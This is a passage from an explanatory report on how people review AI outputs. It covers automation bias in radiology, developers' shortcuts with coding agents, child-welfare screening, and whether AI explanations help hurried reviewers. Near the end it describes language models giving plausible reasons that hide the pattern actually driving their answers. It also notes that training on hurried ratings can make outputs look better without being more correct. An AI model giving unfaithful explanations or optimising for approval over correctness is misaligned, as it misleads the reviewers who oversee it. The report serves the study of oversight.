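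The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one. An employer could have used this difference by sending low-confidence decisions to a second reviewer. With the redesigned display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify the mistakes. This finding rests on 11 missed errors with each display, and the true effect could be close to zero or very large.

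### Why a reasonable process is convincing

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. A reasonable process is good evidence that the agent understood the task, but much weaker evidence that it carried out every step correctly.

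The clerk's agent would produce a similar record whether it copied the right revenue figure or the wrong one. It opened the annual report, found the income statement, read the revenue line and entered the number. It read the wrong column, but a summary of the process leaves out which column it read. The flowchart had the same weakness, which may be why participants detected the fewest errors with it.

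Suppose that 20% of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should then put the chance of an error at

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 17%

If the process is reasonable, the chance that the answer is wrong is still almost 20%. A reviewer who treats that as proof that the answer is right would accept four fifths of the wrong answers. An unreasonable process is more informative, because with the same numbers its answer would be wrong half the time. It therefore makes sense to check the plan and reject answers that rest on a bad one.

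The amount of evidence on the screen also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others checked the arithmetic, which was easy to verify, and missed an error elsewhere. In the clerk's report, checking that 391.2 divided by 391.2 is 1 would feel like progress but would not reveal that one of the figures was from the wrong year.

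The redesigned display probably added to this effect. The researchers prepared it by hand but based it on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have raised confidence. A tick would be better evidence if it came from a separate check.

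Training a model on hurried human ratings can make reviewers more likely to approve its outputs without making those outputs more correct, so developers cannot assume that better-looking work is more accurate.

Participants also had trouble checking for what the agent had not done. A trace lists the websites the agent visited but not a better source it never opened, and one participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The specification helped a little by listing assumptions, such as which breed of dog the agent had chosen when the question allowed several, but a reviewer cannot question an assumption that is missing from the list.

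### What developers read and what they skip

Software developers now review long, connected outputs every day, because coding agents can change many files at once. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used such agents for work, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They wrote instructions, restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones they could test separately.

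The developers rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Some glanced at it, or became suspicious only when a task took unusually long. They looked at the changed code afterwards, but how closely they checked it depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

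Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers use in reviewing finished work. Each replaces a slow check with a quicker one.

| Shortcut | What it saves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the plan | Reading the code | The agent departs from the plan or carries it out badly |
| Treat passing tests as proof | Tracing what the code does | The tests leave out the case that goes wrong |
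| Skim the code, summaries and explanations | Reading them in full | The error is small, or the summary leaves it out |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | Learning the subject first | The developer cannot recognise the error |

Tests are the strongest of these checks because they show what the code does when it runs. But some developers also have the agent write the tests. If the agent gets a requirement wrong, the code and the tests may contain the same error, and the tests will still pass. One developer thought people could stop reading the code if the tests fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted, but said people must then take full responsibility for the tests. The tests would still be difficult to review, though probably shorter than the code.

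Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one case in 400. But two agents given the same ambiguous instruction may well misread it in the same way, and their agreement would then be little evidence that they are right.

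Developers said they feel they have to review everything again after an agent fixes a problem, because the fix may also change other parts of the code. If the agent revises a 600-line change three times, a developer who reads every version in full will read 2,400 lines. Skimming becomes more tempting with each round, even though the latest revision may contain a new error.

Reading someone else's code is also harder than reading one's own. One developer took a long time to work out how to make a very small change, something like a font size, because the agent had written the program. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) reports similar strains from 21 interviews at a large Danish software company, a year after it began adopting AI. Staff remained accountable for code they had not written, and had to understand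 it well enough to answer for it. Alami and colleagues recommend that employers recognise this checking as real work.

Interviews cannot show how many errors developers miss, or how quickly that number grows with the size of a change. Dhanorkar and colleagues also conducted theirs in the summer of 2025, with experienced users who mostly gave agents fairly small tasks. These users found it easy to skip the agent's intermediate steps because there were few of them. Agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a developer who looks only at the plan and test results of such a task leaves far more work unexamined.

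Even reading the whole output may not be enough to check it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit", but that they were not a good judge of Go.

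## How much does knowledge of the field help a reviewer?

The developer who could not judge the Go code had already read every line, so more reading time would not have helped much. They needed to know Go better. A reviewer may lack training in the field, knowledge of the particular case, or knowledge of how the AI tends to fail.

Suppose the clerk is checking the revenue figure of €391.2 million. They know from their accounting training that a group's revenue leaves out sales between its own subsidiaries. They also know the case, so they are aware that this company bought a competitor early in 2025 and that flat revenue would be odd. And they know that the AI often copies from the wrong year, so they look at the column heading. Not every reviewer has all three kinds of knowledge. A qualified accountant may never have heard of the company, and a salesperson who visits it every month may be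 unable to read its accounts. Whether a reviewer knows the AI's usual errors depends largely on whether anyone has documented them.

### Experience and wrong advice

Much of the evidence on training comes from radiology, where people with very different amounts of experience read the same kinds of images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. Its suggestions were right for the ten training images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

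When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, moderate experience helped little. Inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

These figures probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The 80% is the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, not their accuracy without AI, and they would have misgraded some of the images anyway. The AI was also simulated. Its suggestions were all correct at first, which encouraged trust, and then wrong for 30% of the test images.

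If the AI were more accurate, overall accuracy would hide much of the difference between the groups. Suppose the AI were wrong about 5% of images and the radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment. The inexperienced group would be right 76.7% of the time and the very experienced group 80.5%, a gap of about four points, although the very experienced radiologists would be correcting more than twice as many of the AI's errors.

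Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists search 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without it. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

Three of the readers were residents with no more than a year's experience in neuroradiology. They rated the harmless spots as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 without it. Three board-certified radiologists who specialised in neuroradiology rated the spots as certainly clear 19 times both with and without the AI. Three other board-certified radiologists, who did not specialise in neuroradiology,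 did so 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it.

The residents also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. For patients, that might well be worth some unnecessary scans, and the readers agreed that missing an aneurysm was far worse than raising a false alarm. The neuroradiologists already found nearly all of the aneurysms without the AI, so they mainly saved time, with their average reading falling from 154 seconds to 118. Each group had only three people, so one unusual reader could change the result considerably.

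Reviewers who think an AI output is wrong do not always reject it. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. More training would not remove that worry.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 students with 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. The AI was right about only 12 of 21 examinations. When it was right, its feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 among radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. So the radiographers seem to have used the advice more selectively than the students, rather than ignoring it.

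Students also changed their minds more often than radiographers did, after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses compared with 19.3%. But each participant was assigned only three examinations, and over 40% used a mobile phone. The differences in accuracy between students and radiographers were not statistically significant.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine doctors eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Among the radiologists, 27.5% misdiagnosed both of those cases, compared with 41.7% of the other doctors. Everyone received advice, so these figures include people who would have missed the diagnosis without it.

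In one study, researchers gave radiologists advice written entirely by human experts but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower, yet the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, by contrast, people sceptical of AI caught more errors. A low opinion of the advice is evidently not enough if the reviewer cannot come up with a better answer.

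The table compares the least and most experienced groups in each experiment when the AI or the advice was wrong.

| Task | Measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Chose the right grade | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans | Rated a harmless spot as certainly clear | 23.3% | 63.3% |
| Limb X-rays | Change in accuracy after AI feedback | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |
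| Chest X-rays | Rejected both wrong suggestions | 17.3% | 28.3% |

All four experiments suggest that knowledge of the field helps a reviewer, although their measures differ too much to combine. This may be because experts are surer of their own answers when they compare them with the AI's. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people abandoned correct answers far more often when they were guessing than when they felt sure.

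Experts may differ from novices in ways other than experience, because researchers cannot assign experience at random. In a 2022 experiment, Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns randomly assigned information instead. Non-experts chose investments in a simulated peer-to-peer loan market with help from an AI assistant, and some also received knowledge about lending that the researchers had gathered from experts. Those who received it relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and said they trusted it less, but their overall investment performance was no better.

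### A little knowledge of AI

An employer might instead teach reviewers about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it more than people with almost none. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Most participants then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

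Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answer after 20% of the AI's suggestions. As scores rose, this rate climbed to 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The researchers counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the results show more deference but not necessarily more overreliance.

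The background score also measured familiarity more than understanding. Four fifths of the score came from having heard about AI and having experience with it or with programming, and the rest came from two quiz questions. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both questions fully correctly. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was 0.86, so the low rate of switching among the highest scorers comes from a small part of the sample.

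Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were better at matching their trust to the quality of the advice. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military technology, which may explain the difference, but the researchers acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also took part in May 2025, at least two years after the public, and many people became more familiar with AI in between.

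General training in AI does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors trained in AI literacy. A doctor may know that language models make mistakes but not know whether a particular diagnosis is wrong.

### When the reviewer knows something the AI does not

In the radiology experiments, the reviewer and the AI worked from the same image. Reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had information that the AI did not. They answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and decide which reports the county should investigate.

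In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help call workers. The tool uses public records, including those on child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. One statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from the home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The tool converts these into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest score for any child in the case. If any child scores at least 18 for removal, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

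For a time, a technical fault made database searches return zeros for some of the models' inputs, as if the family had no relevant history. Most of the scores shown were still correct or nearly so, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

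Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it flagged wrongly. They were better at recognising scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After social workers visited the families, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high, except in the highest range.

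The workers paid some attention to the tool. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have met the threshold for mandatory investigation, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

The workers could listen to the caller's account and look up the family's records. Those records still contained the correct history, even when the fault had replaced it with zeros in the model. The workers also had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience both helped, and question whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

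The workers may not have noticed any fault in the system. Suppose a caller describes a child in immediate danger, but the screen shows a moderate score. A worker who relies mainly on the caller's account will investigate, and so will depart from the score most often when it is most wrong. A clerk who looks up the revenue figure independently can catch the AI's mistakes in the same way, but not an error in the annual report itself, because the clerk and the AI would both repeat it.

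In this study, a "wrong" score means one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. Even a correctly calculated score can give an inaccurate picture of a family. The 57% does not mean that workers were wrong in most of those cases, since some families needed an investigation regardless of their score. The workers investigated about 45% of all cases. Still, this was real work with real consequences, so it is valuable evidence against the idea that people always defer to a machine. The result also depended on workers having time to look at the other information.

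### When the AI is better than the reviewer

A reviewer who is worse at a task than the AI can still improve its work by correcting more errors than they introduce. If every mistake does equal harm, review improves accuracy when

p × d > (1 − p) × F

where p and d are again the AI's error rate and the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils.

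If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer corrects 80% of them, review improves accuracy as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than 4.2% of the right outputs. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, that limit falls to 0.8%. If a reviewer with less knowledge corrects only 30% of these errors, they must spoil fewer than about one right output in 330 for review to improve accuracy. So reviewers need to be more careful about objecting as the AI improves, although an employer may accept more needless changes if missed errors are especially harmful.

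*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

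They give an example from an earlier study that used the same experimental design for several tasks. The first three rows of the table below are reported results. The last two are estimates that assume people and the AI make mistakes independently, and that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it.

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
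| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| How often people chose correctly when exactly one of the two was right | 60% | 86% |
| How often they would have done so by always siding with the better one | 69% | 61% |

The AI was equally accurate at judging hotel reviews and identifying birds. People judging the reviews could not tell which of its answers were wrong, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. People identifying birds could often tell when the AI was wrong, and together with the AI they did better than either did alone.

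More recent research on generative AI has a similar overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the results varied widely between experiments.

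A trial at Yale shows how far people can fall short of a strong model. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers carry out tasks from their professions. Some worked without AI, and the others could each use one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the work on a scale up to 7.

On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. Working alone, the weaker models scored between 3.3 and 3.7, and the best scored above 6. People with AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong, so they improved on the weaker models' work but fell well short of the best models'. Merali concludes that people brought the quality of the strongest models' output down towards their own level.

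The trial does not quite show that review made good work worse, because participants had a chatbot to help them do the task and nobody gave them a finished answer to check. Someone who asked the model for help with one paragraph might never have seen the excellent report it could have written. The flat average is also uncertain, because each model would have had only about 40 participants if the groups were equal.

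Still, the participants had good reason to use the best answer they could get. They earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if it scored at least 5. Pasting in an unedited answer from one of the best models would have been quick and would usually have earned the bonus. Perhaps they did not recognise how good the answer was, did not ask for a complete one, or felt uncomfortable submitting work that was not their own.

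People's work does sometimes improve when they use a better model. In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) found that grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much as more skilled ones. Doctors in a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion* gained much less. They scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are considerably stronger, so AI probably now outperforms its reviewers on more tasks.

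A reviewer who is worse than the AI at a task can sometimes still judge the result well. Someone who cannot solve a maze can see whether a drawn path crosses a wall. Similarly, a clerk who is slower and less accurate than the AI at extracting figures can compare one figure with one line of the annual report, and should change it if the report plainly says something else. The clerk cannot check the €2 million credit limit this way. If the AI is right more often than the clerk about whether a limit is sound, it will also be right in most of the cases where they disagree, so a clerk who overrules it on a hunch will usually make the decision worse.

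## Do explanations help a reviewer who is short of time?

The clerk can correct the revenue figure because one line of the annual report shows what it should be. Finding that line takes time, so an explanation that pointed to it would help. A different explanation might only make the wrong figure more convincing. Experiments have found both effects. On average, people do only slightly better with an AI's answer and an explanation than with the answer alone, but that average combines very different kinds of explanation.

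### What an explanation lets the reviewer check

Suppose the insurer's software can show one of six kinds of explanation beside a figure or a recommended credit limit. The times in the table are rough guesses at how long the clerk's work takes.

| Kind | What the clerk sees | What the clerk can check with it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | The words that most affected the output | Whether the system used relevant text | Seconds, but judging the answer means reading the text around them |
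| Heat map | A scanned page with the most influential areas in colour | Whether the system used the right part of the image | A glance, but judging the answer means reading the page |
| Similar cases | Three earlier companies and their credit limits | Whether those companies really resemble this one | Several minutes |
| Written reasons | A paragraph arguing for the limit | Whether the argument makes sense | Under a minute to read, much longer to check its facts |
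| Cited passage | The line of the report that contains the figure | Whether the source supports the answer | Seconds, if the passage includes the column heading |
| Stated confidence | "87% likely to be right" | Nothing about this answer | A second |

Highlights and heat maps can reveal that a system used the wrong material, but a system can also use the right material and misread it. They may also raise suspicions that do not improve a reviewer's decisions. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

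Stated confidence gives no reasons, but it can help a hurried clerk decide which fields to open, provided that answers marked 87% are right about 87% of the time. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 37.5% of an AI's mistakes when they saw its confidence and 16.2% when they saw a fluent explanation. The differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox", but later gave it a more cautious title and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

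### Evidence that explanations mostly persuade

Early experiments often found that people did better when an AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people, so explanations could raise people's accuracy just by making them follow the AI more often, even if they learned nothing from them. They therefore tested an AI that was about as accurate as its users, on three datasets. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

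If a person and an AI are equally accurate, the AI is right in half of the cases where only one of them is. Accuracy stayed the same because an explanation that makes the person side with the AI more often, whether or not the AI is right, will correct as many mistakes as it causes.

Language models write more convincing explanations than earlier systems could, but the results have been similar. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. No version meaningfully changed accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. There was some evidence that the explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions.

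More detail can also make a mistake harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The model multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added the results. Some participants saw this calculation, while others saw only the predicted price.

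The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without the model made better estimates than people with it. The model helped on ordinary apartments, and people would have done even better there by copying its predictions.

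Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible calculation gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the odd layout. When the researchers added a note in their last experiment pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the calculation essentially disappeared. People who saw the calculation also corrected more of the model's mistakes when they had first estimated the prices themselves.

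Medical images are a harder test because mistakes do more harm and the reviewers are trained. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians case descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, along with an AI model's predictions. A deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when it showed only its predictions and by 9.1 points when it also showed heat maps. The difference was not statistically significant, so the heat maps did little to protect the clinicians from the model's bias.

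### Written reasons under a countdown

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how AI recommendations, with and without written reasons, affected people's decisions on real applications. MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social projects, had received 531 entries for a health challenge. The researchers chose 48 and asked 228 people, 72 of them experts, to decide which should go on to the next round. Each person worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation, or with its recommendation and reasons. A 2.5-minute countdown ran for every entry in all conditions.

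The effect of the reasons depended on whether GPT-4's objection was factual or a matter of opinion. Factual objections included the lack of a working prototype, while matters of opinion were mainly about whether an entry was good enough for outside review.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without AI | Passed with the recommendation | Passed with recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on factual grounds | 41% | 18% | 21% |
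| Reject on grounds of opinion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

GPT-4's written reasons made no significant difference to rejections on factual grounds, but they made screeners noticeably more willing to reject an application on matters of opinion. Experts and non-experts responded alike. A screener can check an application for a prototype, but no sentence in it shows whether it deserves an outside reviewer's time, so on that question GPT-4's reasons may have been the most definite information on the screen.

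The countdown probably contributed to the deference. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words on each of five criteria. Reading all of it takes over four minutes at a typical 240 words a minute, not counting the application. Screeners had 2.5 minutes, so they must have skimmed or read selectively. But the time limit never varied, so the experiment could not measure how much of the deference came from haste.

Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with outside judges' ratings to see whether the extra deference led to worse decisions. In their first analysis, people given bare recommendations picked better entries than people also given reasons or people without AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that both AI groups did better than people without AI, and that reasons added nothing. Wright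 (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not and led people to reject more entries that an expert panel would have kept. Reasons did not improve on the bare recommendation in any of the three accounts, and it is unclear whether a recommendation with reasons is better than no AI.

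### Evidence that explanations help when they make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues draw a different lesson from results like these. Applying their cost-benefit account to explanations, they argue that an explanation will not change what people do if it takes as much effort to check as the original task (Stanford HAI, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, 2023).

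The main task in one study was finding the way out of a maze. An AI named an exit, and in some conditions it also marked the route to it. When the maze was hard, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the exit. When the maze was easy, people could solve it themselves and the route made little difference. The benefit also depended on how easy the explanation was to use.

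Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue, as a general principle, that an explanation helps a person decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the system reached its answer, which usually isn't enough to tell whether the answer is right.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different parts of the formula p × q × D > c, which tells a reviewer when a check is worthwhile. A persuasive paragraph lowers the reviewer's estimate of p, the chance of an error, and so makes a check seem less valuable. A cited passage lowers c, the time a check takes. In the original example, a 20-minute check was worthwhile only if more than 4.2% of outputs were wrong. If a citation cuts the check to five minutes, that threshold falls to about 1%.

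Software often supplies a written explanation along with a citation, and the explanation can cancel the benefit of the citation. If the explanation convinces a reviewer that the chance of an error is only 1%, checking the source seems to save 4.8 minutes on average but take five. The reviewer will skip the check even though the source is one click away.

MIT Solve's results fit this account fairly well. Reasons influenced screeners most where they had no good way to check them. Among screeners who saw reasons, those who clicked around an application more were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual grounds. This is what we would expect if some of them were checking the stated facts, although screeners who already disagreed with the rejection may simply have clicked more.

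### Full document, passages or an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of support in a task much like the clerk's. They had 162 people judge 15 answers that an AI had apparently extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants saw the full article, a third saw three passages from it, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

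The researchers report times, overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. The last three rows of the table are estimates from those averages, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
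| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Wrong answers caught per hour of work | 17 | 26 | 17 |

Overall accuracy was similar across the three kinds of support, and the differences were not significant. But people with the AI's explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and made up for most of this by rejecting very few right ones. The explanation mainly made them less willing to reject answers. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, was only slightly lower than with the full article (about 1.8 against 2.0).

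The last row matters most to a reviewer with a long queue. People given the AI's explanation worked almost twice as fast as people given the full article, but they caught no more errors per hour. People given passages caught about 50% more. They also rejected more correct answers, which would be expensive for an insurer whose AI is usually right. At an error rate of 5%, a clerk who behaved like them would reject about four correct figures for every wrong one caught.

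The experiment was a severe test of the AI's explanations. Irons and colleagues had instructed the language model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had good reason to believe the explanations. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes identified an answer as wrong. A model instructed to look for errors might have done much better, so the result shows the danger of one-sided explanations, not of all AI-written support.

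The test probably overstated how much the passages help. Software chose them by looking for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer. Some of the wrong answers were not in the article at all, so no paragraph could support them. One, for example, placed a Scottish study in Alberta. But a search for the clerk's €391.2 million would return the revenue line, which would seem to confirm the mistake if the passage left out the column headings.

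Passages also worked less well for answers that drew on several parts of an article. When the answer was a place or a piece of technology, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. When it was a list or summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI's explanation, and slightly but not significantly more accurate than people with passages. A passage may leave out the sentence that shows what a summary has missed.

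### Cited evidence in a busy court

Courts in the United States issue millions of default judgments each year. A court can issue one when the person being sued does not respond, which happens in 94% of debt cases in Los Angeles. The court still has to confirm that the company claiming the money has met the legal requirements. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average about 55 pages, or a little over four seconds a page if they read everything.

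Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had approved. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% claimed too much money, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first. They then worked with the court to build an assistant that recommends a decision on each requirement and cites the evidence for it.

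The assistant's language model first selects quotations and tables from the case file, and software discards any it cannot find in the original. The model then writes its recommendation and a short explanation from what remains. It cannot cite an invented quotation, but it can still choose the wrong quotation or miss another that contradicts it. Reviewers can open the original page with the quotation highlighted.

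After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, six with the assistant and six without. On average, their judgments of requirements were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant and took 12.8 seconds (26%) less.

The assistant helped most on requirements that involve searching through many pages. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment, where students also took a third less time, and from 86% to 95% on the amount of the debt. The assistant usually saved less time on requirements where students knew where to look, or had to think harder once they had found the evidence. In total, the figures work out to 75 of 89 defects found with the assistant and 67 without it. Most of the additional defects found were claims for more money than the original complaint had asked for.

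These results do not show how much the citations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, so the aided students could have improved just by copying it. They evidently did more than copy, because they caught most of its mistakes. On six requirements they were slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than the assistant. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

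Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues that comes closer to isolating the effect of the form of support. When 206 law students read legal complaints, AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. One possible reason is that a careful reader has to check a summary against the original document, while highlights appear in the document itself.

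### When the reasons are not the real reasons

An AI's written explanation may not be a record of how it reached its answer, even if it looks like one. A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces the rest of its text, by generating words that are likely to follow. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning about an application was not a record of how it made its decision.

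In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

A clerk checking a revenue figure can ignore the AI's explanation once they have found the right line in the annual report. If the report gives €412.6 million, an output of €391.2 million is wrong, whatever reasons came with it.

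An explanation can mislead a clerk reviewing a credit limit if it leaves out the AI's main reason. Suppose the AI recommends a low limit mainly because of the country where the company is based, but its explanation discusses only the company's debts. The clerk checks every figure in the explanation, finds them all correct and approves the limit without considering the country. A clerk who reads the explanation without checking the figures is in an even weaker position, because they can judge only whether the argument sounds sensible.

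To find out whether the country influenced the limit, someone would have to change only the country and see whether the limit changes. Worledge and colleagues did this with defendants' names. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, with names that Americans associate with different races and genders, and found that the assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. A reviewer with two minutes per case doesn't have time for such a test, but a developer can run it once before anyone uses the system.

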